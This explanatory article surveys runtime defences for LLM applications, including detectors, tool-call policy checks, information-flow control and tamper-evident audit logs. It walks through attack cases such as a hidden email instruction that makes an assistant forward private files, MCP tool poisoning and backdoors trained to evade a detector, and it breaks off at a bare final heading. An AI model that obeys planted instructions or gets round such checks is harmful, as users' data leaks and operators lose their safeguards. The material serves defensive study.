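# Runtime detection and blocking of attacks on LLM applications, and tamper-evident audit logs

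## Attacks on LLM applications and where a runtime defence sits

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that sorts a user's mail, is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the output. It often has access to data and tools. In some applications, called agents, the model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as sending an email or reading a file. The application's ordinary code runs the function and returns the result to the model.

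Anyone who can get text into an LLM's input can try to steer the model. A runtime defence is software that inspects an LLM application's inputs, outputs and tool calls while the application runs, and can allow, alter, stop or record them. It writes its records to an audit log, which others can use later to establish what happened. The log is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed, so some designers make logs tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected.

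### One stream of text

Suppose a program summarises mail. It joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched messages into one long text, which it sends to the model. LLM-based agents generally work this way, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Attackers exploit the lack of separation between instructions and data by planting instructions in material that looks like ordinary data.

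Nothing inside the model restores the separation between instructions and data. The model receives all the text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C contrasts this with databases that take commands in SQL. Attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data.

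Willison (2022), a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post of 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation task and followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. Willison wished for an interface with one place for instructions and another for data, but added a note in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

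Developers can still mark untrusted passages, or train a model to give them less weight. In July 2025 Microsoft described the marking it uses as a probabilistic defence, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only lower the risk and limit the damage, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

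### The types of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the user types this text. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and make a political threat.

In indirect injection, the injected text arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. The user is often the victim and may never see the injected text, whereas in a direct attack the user is the attacker and the application's operator is usually the one harmed. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides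 a line in a CV so that a recruiter's screening software approves it.

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. It can overlap with injection, since planted text may contain a jailbreak, but the two call for different defences. If an injection makes the model forward a file in a polite email, a filter that looks for forbidden material won't flag the email because it contains none.

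Connecting an application to tools exposes it to further attacks. Many applications now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an application connects to an MCP server, it loads each tool's name and description into the text that the model reads. Whoever runs the server can put instructions in the description, an attack known as tool poisoning. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) classes it as a form of indirect injection, and as the most prevalent and damaging weakness on the application's side of the connection. Tools can also carry labels about how they behave, but the MCP specification treats every such label as a hint that applications should distrust by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

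A misleading tool description can manipulate a model even if the tool itself never runs. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) built test cases around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and added one poisoned tool to each case. The poisoned tool never ran, but its description led the model to misuse a legitimate tool for the attacker's purpose or to change a detail of a call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid outputs on average, and in 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but software that monitors only calls to the poisoned tool will still miss this kind of attack.

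*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups tool-level attacks by when they occur. While the model is planning, a deceptive tool name or description can lead it to choose the wrong tool. During the call, a tool can request information it does not need, and the model may supply it. After the call, the tool can return a false result that contains instructions.

An attacker may also need only a tool that the assistant is already permitted to use. For example, an assistant allowed to send email could send the wrong file to the wrong person. Microsoft adds that data can leak through links and images in the model's answer, or through a tool that writes to a public place.

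### An email assistant about to forward private files

In one example attack, an assistant has permission to read a user's mail, search the user's files and send messages. The user asks only for a summary of the morning's mail. The application fetches the new messages and passes them to the model. One message, from a stranger, contains instructions the user cannot see, telling the model to find the user's private files and forward them to an outside address. The model makes a tool call to search the files and receives their contents. It then makes a second tool call to send the stranger an email with the files attached.

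In 2023, Greshake and colleagues listed attacks on personal assistants that read email, access personal data and send mail. A similar flaw was later found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the firm Aim Security rated the flaw critical and said an attacker could have extracted sensitive information from a user's connected services without the user clicking anything. Microsoft patched it and reported that nobody had exploited it in real attacks.

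### Five checkpoints

Between the user's request and the departing email there are five points at which a runtime defence could act.

| Checkpoint | What passes it in the email example | What a check there can look for |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The request for a summary | Direct injection and jailbreaks (here there are none) |
| Retrieved content | The stranger's message, before the model reads it | Instructions hidden in material from outside |
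| Tool call | The file search, then the request to send an email | Actions that the user's task does not need; unknown recipients |
| Tool result | The private files, on their way back to the model | Further planted instructions; data that should travel no further |
| Outgoing message | The email with its attachments, and the summary on the user's screen | Private data; links or images that would carry it out |

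The stranger's email would pass two of these points on its way out. A defence can inspect the function and recipient in the request at the tool call, and the email's contents at the outgoing message. Tool descriptions belong under retrieved content because they are also text from outside, although they arrive when the application connects to a server, often before the user has typed anything.

Two kinds of component do the checking. A detector scores text or an action for signs of attack. A policy check applies a fixed rule about what a tool call may do, whether or not anyone suspects an attack. To catch the stranger's message among the retrieved content, a detector has to recognise it, and attackers can word an instruction in endless ways. A rule against emailing private files to unknown addresses works without recognising the attack. It stops the email in the example, and would also stop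 one that the model produced by mistake. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks, includes both cases in its list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes one entry for attacks that change an agent's goal and another for misuse of legitimate tools, which can also result from an ambiguous request or too many permissions. However, the fixed rule will also stop a user who wants to email a tax return to a new accountant.

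Several sources lean towards rules of this kind without giving up on detectors. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) release announcing its latest list for LLM applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and placing enforceable controls around what a system can reach and do. David C wants designers to put more weight on safeguards that contain no language model. Microsoft runs a detector on incoming content and also blocks some known routes by which data could leak, so an injection the detector misses need not lead to a leak.

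### Two kinds of error and four rates

A detector can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or miss an attack. In the email example, a false positive might withhold a message sent by the user's bank, while a miss lets the stranger's instructions reach the model.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, of which 10 are attacks, and the detector flags 9 of the attacks along with 20 of the harmless messages. Three different shares follow:

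- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 20 of 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks: 9 of 29, or about 31%.

All three describe the same detector on the same morning, so a bare statement that a product is "90% accurate" leaves a buyer guessing.

The attack success rate measures the whole application. It is the share of attack attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A malicious message that the detector misses does no harm if the model ignores it or a policy check stops the forwarding, so an application with a mediocre detector can still have a low attack success rate.

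Attack success rates depend heavily on how attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Yet every model gave way at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, and that matters more to a patient attacker than the low average. Repeating an attack can itself raise the success rate. In earlier experiments, CAISI tried to make an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. These averages also don't show how harmful each attack would be, since the tasks ranged from sending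 an innocuous email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files.

### A log that shows its changes

If the private files do leak, someone will have to work out how. David C advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include all of the model's inputs and outputs, and its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and failed calls in the log may reveal the early attempts.

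An intruder, or an employee with something to hide, has a reason to edit such a log. If the log is tamper-evident, a later check can detect that a past entry was changed or removed, typically by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if the data change. This is weaker protection than storage that prevents all alteration, because a person may still be able to alter the log and detection does not restore lost entries, but it is often easier to build.

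Neither kind of protection covers an event that was never logged. Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. If the email assistant's software fails to record the request to send, no entry has changed, so a check for tampering will pass.

### Kinds of evidence, and why they can disagree

Published designs explain how a defence works, and theoretical results set limits on what any filter can achieve. Researchers measure a detector's recall and false positive rate by running it on labelled attacks and harmless texts. They measure the attack success rate by testing a complete application against an attacker. Figures from deployed systems come from real traffic, but cover only what operators notice and choose to disclose. For audit logs, cryptographic proofs hold under their stated assumptions, while measurements show whether a particular implementation catches tampering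 and how much delay it adds. Laws and technical standards specify what an operator must record, but they don't establish whether the record can be trusted.

Results from these sources can conflict even when all of them are correct. On one set of simulated office tasks, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop them. The lower figure measures resistance to attacks already in circulation, while the higher one measures resistance to an adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack accordingly.

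Expert judgement and incident counts also differ. OWASP's 2026 list ranks prompt injection first among the risks to LLM applications, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by raw incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims seldom noticed them.

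## Published designs: screening the text a model reads and writes

A detector can inspect the stranger's message before the email assistant's model acts on it. Published designs do this in four main ways. Some compare the text with a list of suspicious patterns, some pass it to a small model trained on earlier attacks, some ask a second language model whether it is an attack, and some measure the internal activity of the assistant's own model as it reads the text.

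A design document shows which text a detector inspects and when. This is enough to identify some attacks the detector can't catch. For example, a detector that scans only what the user types will miss an instruction in a fetched email. The document doesn't show how often the detector is right about the text it inspects. Designers often publish test results too, but they sometimes test on attacks they wrote themselves.

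### Rules

A rule-based detector looks for wording that often appears in attacks. It first puts the text into a standard form, because a computer can store the same visible phrase in many ways. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) describes a defence that does this for agents running on the OpenClaw gateway software. PRISM converts variant characters to standard ones, decodes some encoded characters, removes invisible ones and tidies the formatting. It then searches for patterns such as attempts to override the developer's instructions, requests for passwords and commands that misuse tools. The weights of the matched patterns add up to a score, with extra points if the decoding exposed something suspicious. Suppose an override phrase carried 40 points and a request for passwords 30. A message with both would score 70 and exceed a threshold of 60, while a message with only one would pass.

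Rules can also depend on where a passage came from. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, built a gateway that labels each part of a request as system instructions, developer's template, user's text or retrieved document, in descending order of authority. It blocks the request if a forbidden pattern appears in the user's text or a retrieved document. If a passage merely imitates the markings of a higher-authority part, the gateway can strip the markings and let the rest through. These checks added a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds.

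Rules match words rather than meaning, so they can flag a security newsletter that quotes an attack and may miss an attack in new wording. Li's rules correctly classified only 15 of 30 short texts. The published precision and recall imply that they caught 10 of 16 attacks and flagged 9 of 14 harmless texts. Li wrote half of the texts to be difficult, with attacks that depend on context and harmless quotations of suspicious phrases, so the rules would probably do better on ordinary mail. Alam and colleagues reported no errors on 150 samples of their own, but warned that the set was too small and uniform to guarantee anything. The difference between 50% and 100% accuracy is probably due more to the choice of test texts than to the rules.

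### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a small neural network that turns a text into a score, usually between 0 and 1. Its developers train it on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, adjusting its internal numbers until the attacks tend to score high. Software then flags texts that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed attacks.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a pair of such classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Large language models typically have billions. Each classifier labels a text "benign" or "malicious". The larger one covers attacks in several languages, while the smaller one suits developers who need only English and can accept a slightly lower detection rate. Classifiers of this kind are fast. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed four of them at 0.012 to 0.014 seconds per item.

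Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. If one flagged segment is enough to flag the whole text, longer texts are more likely to be flagged wrongly. With a 1% false positive rate per segment and independent errors, a harmless document of 20 segments has about an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99²⁰). Splitting can also separate an instruction from the sentence that explains it.

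A classifier learns from its training examples, so it may give low scores to unfamiliar kinds of attack and high scores to an application's unusual but harmless texts. Meta therefore suggests further training on data from the application. That won't supply missing context, however. A classifier that receives only the message can't determine whether the user asked the assistant to act on it, and a request to forward a file reads much the same from a manager as from a stranger.

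### A second language model as judge

A model judge is a general-purpose language model with a fixed prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure they used at Google DeepMind. Software adds the text being screened to a prompt that explains what to look for, sends both to the model, and extracts a verdict from the reply. A developer can also include the user's request, which gives the judge the information it needs to flag an unrelated action, such as forwarding private files when the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail.

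This flexibility adds delay and expense. Zou and colleagues timed PromptArmor, a detector that works this way, at 1.04 seconds per item, nearly 90 times as long as the fastest classifier. Kramár and colleagues write that using a judge as capable as the protected model to check every interaction could double the cost of running the service.

A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings on 10,054 harmless prompts and indirect injections. Recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. An operator can gradually adjust the balance between recall and false positives in a classifier by changing its threshold, but a judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold, so the operator has to rewrite the prompt and test it again. Wording doesn't always matter this much. Kramár and colleagues tried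 eight alternative prompts for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and none gave a significant improvement.

The judge is also open to prompt injection, since it is itself a language model reading the attacker's text.

### Activation probes

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. In the simplest version, the activations for token *j* form a vector x_j, and the probe has a learned weight vector w of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results to get a token score, w · x_j. It then averages the scores over the whole text, adds a constant, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and compares that number with a threshold.

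PIShield uses only the last token's activations, which carry information from all the earlier tokens. Zou and colleagues took 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 into which they had inserted instructions, ran them through Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and trained one linear classifier per layer. They kept the layer that worked best on texts held back from training. The method depends on the model having been trained to follow instructions. No layer gave good results in a version of the same model without that training.

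Probes add little computation when they read the protected model's activations, because the model has to compute those anyway. But only someone who controls the model can read them, so an operator who rents a closed model from another company must run a second, open model just for detection. Zou and colleagues did this, at 0.033 seconds per item. That is slower than a small classifier but far faster than a judge, because the second model reads the text without writing a reply.

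PIShield looks for instructions in material that should contain only data, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions can trigger it. This is a problem for an email assistant because ordinary mail is full of requests. *BASIS* (2026) addresses a related problem with two probes. The first estimates whether an injection is present, the second estimates whether it would succeed, and the system rejects the input only if both scores are high. The system therefore blocks fewer messages whose injections would have failed anyway, but it also lets through some injections it has detected because the second probe predicts they would fail.

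Averaging token scores can hide a short attack in a long text. If ten tokens of an attack score +5 each and harmless tokens score −1 each, the average is +2 in a 20-token message but −0.94 in a 1,000-token message. Kramár and colleagues found this effect in very long prompts, where a probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of them but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The design they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window. It missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. These figures concern users who ask for help with cyberattacks, so they support the design's handling of length but don't measure how well it detects injected instructions.

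### Detecting unusual processing

Ordinary probes need examples of attacks to learn from. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, tried to do without them. Their method uses a calibration set of harmless texts, 200 in most of their tests, to establish how activations normally change from one layer to the next. It then flags inputs that produce unusual changes, in four steps:

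1. At the last token of the input, subtract each layer's activations from those of the next layer.
2. For each entry in the resulting vector, subtract the calibration mean and divide by the calibration standard deviation. The length of this adjusted vector is the layer's distance from normal.
3. Put the layers' distances on a common scale and combine them into one score, allowing for the fact that some layers tend to vary together. A moderate shift across many layers can then count as much as a large shift in one.
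4. If the score exceeds a threshold, return a safe message instead of the model's answer.

The check runs before the model writes anything and reduced throughput by less than 0.1%. Min and colleagues tested it on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In email and programming tasks, it flagged every injection written in ordinary language. When the injection was code and the task was also about code, it caught between 43% and 100% of injections, depending on the model. The method also covers jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours planted during training that a particular trigger activates).

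The method raises many false alarms, partly because its threshold is set so that 10% of harmless calibration texts exceed it. The measured false positive rates were higher, at 12–16% in the backdoor tests and 13–19% in the injection tests. At the injection-test rates, 990 harmless messages would trigger roughly 130 to 190 alarms. The calibration texts must also resemble the application's real traffic, since a general set didn't transfer to email or programming questions. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors specifically to avoid detection, most still failed, but one type succeeded in 76.5% of cases at the strongest setting. They didn't test injections or jailbreaks written by an attacker who knew the method.

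### Cascades

A cascade runs a fast check on every item and a slower check on only the suspicious ones. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive, including 100 attacks. A small classifier takes 0.01 seconds per message, and its operator has set a low threshold so that it misses few attacks. A model judge then takes one second to check each message the classifier flags.

| Stage | Messages examined | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Computing time |
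|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 10,000 | 95 of 100 | 905 of 9,900 | 100 seconds |
| Model judge | 1,000 | 90 of 95 | 9 of 905 | 1,000 seconds |

The cascade catches 90% of the attacks with a false positive rate of about 0.09%. It uses 1,100 seconds of computing time, whereas the judge alone would need 10,000, but a suspicious message is still delayed by more than a second. The five attacks that the classifier missed never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could not raise recall above 95%.

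Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts an input if the probe's score is below a low threshold, flags it if the score is above a high one, and sends it to the judge only if the score falls in between. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the cascade made fewer errors than the judge alone at about a fiftieth of the running cost. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and the uncertainty ranges of most settings overlapped, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

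In PRISM, the rules first screen the text that tools return, and only text that matches a suspicious pattern reaches the judge. The cascade therefore misses any attack that the rules miss. Li reports that adding a judge raised the number of correctly classified texts from 15 to 26 of 30, but that test used prepared verdicts instead of a live model's answers. The test shows that the parts work together but provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy.

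Cascades also fix their routing rule before the input arrives. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) criticises this and proposes choosing a detector for each input instead.

### Prompt Shields: a commercial detector

Microsoft sells a text detector called Prompt Shields to developers who build on its Foundry platform. Microsoft describes it as a continually updated classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. Elsewhere Microsoft mentions an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several classifiers.

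The product has two shields because attacks arrive by different routes. According to Microsoft's documentation, the shield for user prompts scans what the user types for fake conversation turns, role-play, encoded requests and attempts to change the system's rules. The shield for documents scans third-party material for hidden instructions, including commands to extract data, commit fraud or gain access to other systems. It can scan user input and tool responses. In the email example, the stranger's message arrives in a tool response, so only the document shield would apply, and only if the operator had enabled it for tool responses. When attacks are missed, the documentation first suggests checking that the guardrail is switched on and covers the places where attacks arrive.

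Prompt Shields records whether it found an attack in a "detected" field and whether it blocked the content in a separate "filtered" field. The documentation's sample reply shows a jailbreak with "detected" true and "filtered" false. This happens when the operator has chosen detect-only mode, which annotates attacks rather than blocking them. A log that kept only the "filtered" field would lose the detection. Even with both fields, a missed attack looks the same as a harmless message, because both produce two false values.

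Microsoft suggests that operators who have trouble with false positives switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt trusted sources from document scanning. Annotating still records each detection but doesn't block anything. Exempted material gets no verdict, so document scanning won't detect an attack that someone places in a trusted source.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a monitoring service, can also pass detections to an organisation's security staff. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists separate alerts for jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields blocked and for those it only detected. An attempt that was only detected may have passed because of the operator's filter settings or because the detector's confidence was low. Staff need to know which, so they can decide whether to reconsider the settings or look more closely at the message. Operators can choose whether alerts include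 the suspicious parts of prompts and responses, which Microsoft says helps with sorting the alerts. Prompt-based alerts depend on the platform's content filter, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the service. An undated answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site says that Defender's AI protection scans only text, not images or audio.

The documentation describes in detail what the two shields inspect and report, but gives no recall or false positive rate for either. A buyer can use it to decide where to place the shields, but needs separate tests to learn how many attacks they catch.

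### Language Model Security Modules: probes inside the server

A probe's score offers no protection unless other software acts on it. In *Language Model Security Modules*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built such software, called LMSM, into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. LMSM takes scores from interchangeable probes or similar detectors, applies the operator's rules to them, and holds back the model's answer until the rules have run.

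Doing this reliably is hard because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. Requests constantly join and leave the batch, and their positions in it can change. If software attaches a score to a position rather than to a request, one user's score can determine another user's answer. LMSM ties every score to the request's identifier and clears old scores when a new request arrives. Zhang and colleagues found no mix-ups in 37,488 processed requests. When they removed these two protections from one version of the system, the server released answers to 878 requests that it refused with them in place.

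LMSM also records whether each required check ran. If one didn't, the system fails closed, sending the user a fixed refusal instead of the model's answer. One version checks once, after 64 tokens, and doesn't examine anything the model writes after that. For shorter answers, the operator decides in advance whether to release or refuse them. A second version checks after every token.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Without LMSM, 39.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, led to a harmful answer. With the 64-token check, this fell to 3.3%. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. On 224 HarmBench requests about behaviours the team had not used during development, the rate of harmful answers fell from 36.2% to 2.2%. A different program for judging the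 answers gave higher rates, 50.1% without the check and 8.4% with it, so the improvement is more certain than the exact rates. LMSM intervened in 2.2% of 3,042 ordinary requests.

The server kept at least 96% of its normal throughput, the rate at which it produces text for all users combined. Individual users may still notice a longer wait, because LMSM holds the whole answer until the model finishes. Releasing text as the model writes it would shorten the wait, but the server could not withdraw words it had already sent.

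Running a logged request again may give a different verdict. In these tests, Zhang and colleagues submitted each prompt twice, and under the server's default settings the probes gave the two copies different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. The server's arithmetic varies slightly depending on which other requests share the batch, which can change both the generated text and the scores. For each intervention, LMSM records the rule, score, threshold and policy version, so an investigator can see why the system acted without reproducing the decision.

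Zhang and colleagues ask separately whether the server applies a policy correctly and whether the policy recognises harm. Their design and tests give strong evidence that the server applies policies correctly in the configurations they support. Their evidence that the policies recognise harm is narrower, because they tested only single requests from users, not retrieved documents or tool results, and didn't test attackers who adapt to a particular probe. The results therefore give little evidence about the stranger's email. They suggest that a probe for injected instructions could run in the same framework and stop the model's response before those instructions reach a tool, but they have not tested one there.

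## Published designs: checking tool calls and choosing a response

The stranger's message does no damage until the email assistant acts on it, and the assistant has far fewer tools than there are ways to word an instruction. Some builders therefore put the decisive check at the tool call. Microsoft Defender does this for agents that customers build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Before a tool runs, Copilot Studio sends Defender the call's parameters, the results of earlier steps and information about the user (Microsoft, 2026). Defender evaluates the action's intent and destination, then allows or blocks it.

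A policy check tests only whether the tool, its arguments and the destination fall within fixed limits, so judging intent still requires a detector. A published design shows which actions the check would stop, provided that every call passes through it and the operator has written the right rules. Finding out how much useful work the rules would also block requires testing.

### Allow-lists, arguments and destinations

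The simplest policy check is an allow-list, which names the tools an agent may use. Argument checks also limit what the agent may pass to those tools. For example, the email assistant might be allowed to send mail, but only to addresses in the user's contacts and never with files from a private folder.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) applies the idea to passwords and access keys. An agent usually holds the key to each service it uses, so an injected instruction can make it reveal the key. In CapSeal, a separate program called the broker holds the key. The agent first requests permission for one kind of action, such as sending data to one path on one host. For each later request, the broker checks that the permission is still valid and within its quota, that the message doesn't repeat an earlier one, and that the host, path, size and structure of the data match what it approved. If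 these checks pass, the broker adds the key, makes the request itself and removes credentials from the reply. The agent can't reveal the key because it never receives it, but it can still misuse its permission within the approved limits. The protection assumes that the attacker doesn't control the computer running the broker.

Other checks examine outgoing data and its destination. PRISM, Li's defence for the OpenClaw gateway, blocks calls to private network addresses, sorts outside domains into tiers, and scans outgoing messages for text that looks like a credential. Such scans suit access keys, which often have a recognisable format, but not private letters, which have no such format.

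Fixed lists of destinations are often too loose or too strict. In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) give the example of fetching a public web page, which is harmless unless the address contains private data. They tested three fixed settings on 17 office-style tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol with nobody to approve actions. For the attack tests, they assumed the worst case, that the attacker fully controls the model's output once the injected text reaches the model.

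| Setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Loose: allows everything | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard: protects key files, allows common sites | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict: read-only files, almost no network | 47.1% | 0% |

### Tracking where data came from

A check can also take account of the data's history. Information-flow control, an old idea in computer security, attaches labels to data and carries them along as software copies and combines it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it into a Microsoft system for agents called FIDES. Each piece of data has two labels:

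- **Integrity** is either trusted or untrusted. Anything that draws on both kinds is untrusted.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read document *x*, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read document *y*, then only Bob and Carol may read a text *z* that draws on both. In symbols, readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with the tool's policy. One rule allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. For tools that send data, an operator can require a call to satisfy both rules or accept a call that satisfies either one.

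The stranger's attack violates both rules. By the time the assistant tries to forward the private files, it has read an untrusted message, and the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the files. A user might instead ask the assistant to send a tax return to a new accountant. The accountant isn't a permitted reader either, but nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, so a policy that requires only one of the rules to be met would allow the email, while a ban on unknown recipients would block it.

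Under these rules, once the assistant has read one outside email, everything it decides counts as untrusted, and it can do very little. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. It stores each message in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the user wants a summary sent to a colleague, the planning model passes the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model puts its summary in another variable, which the planning model sends without reading.

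Some tasks depend on a message's content, such as adding a calendar entry if someone has requested a meeting. For these tasks, the planning model can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. The answer is a single bit, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With policy checks on, no injection made FIDES break its policies. But FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. Without attacks, it completed 59% of office tasks, compared with 75%, and 47.6% of messaging tasks, compared with 93.3%. Many of the failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Other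 failures came from the model's poor handling of variables, and a stronger model helped with these. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
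2. An interpreter runs the program. When a step needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

An injected instruction can't add a step to the plan, but it can corrupt a value, such as the extracted address, and the tags are meant to catch that corruption. CaMeL applies its policies only when each call is made, so a long plan can run almost to the end before CaMeL stops it at a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the program before it starts. Their software converts it into a map of possible execution paths and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without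 approval. If it finds one, it sends a description of the path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at writing programs. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites reductions in task completion of up to 30% for defences of this kind.

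Text scanners can't read some material, such as an instruction hidden in an image, until one of the agent's own tools decodes it. A more recent proposal, *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), applies labels to such material, on the principle "contain, do not detect". Its software sits between the agents and their MCP tools and labels the output of every decoding tool untrusted, whatever the text says. It signs each label with a secret key so that an agent passing the text on can't alter the label unnoticed. The software also keeps its own record of the untrusted data that has entered each agent's context. Before a critical call, such as sending email, it checks that record rather than the labels an agent presents, and blocks the call if it finds untrusted data.

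In a test with 24 attacks, this design stopped all of them, while two text scanners each missed 15. The team had written the attacks to defeat keyword matching, so the results don't measure how well the scanners would do on ordinary attacks. A simpler label tracker without signatures also stopped all 24. The signatures and the separate record helped only in further tests, where a compromised agent forged or substituted labels.

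The design also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. Yocam and colleagues added a logged step in which a person or a policy can declare one such value trusted, and all three tasks then succeeded. Three tasks are too few to estimate how often the design would block legitimate work in an office. The guarantee also depends on the operator registering every decoding tool and routing every call and message between agents through the software.

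### OpenClaw PRISM

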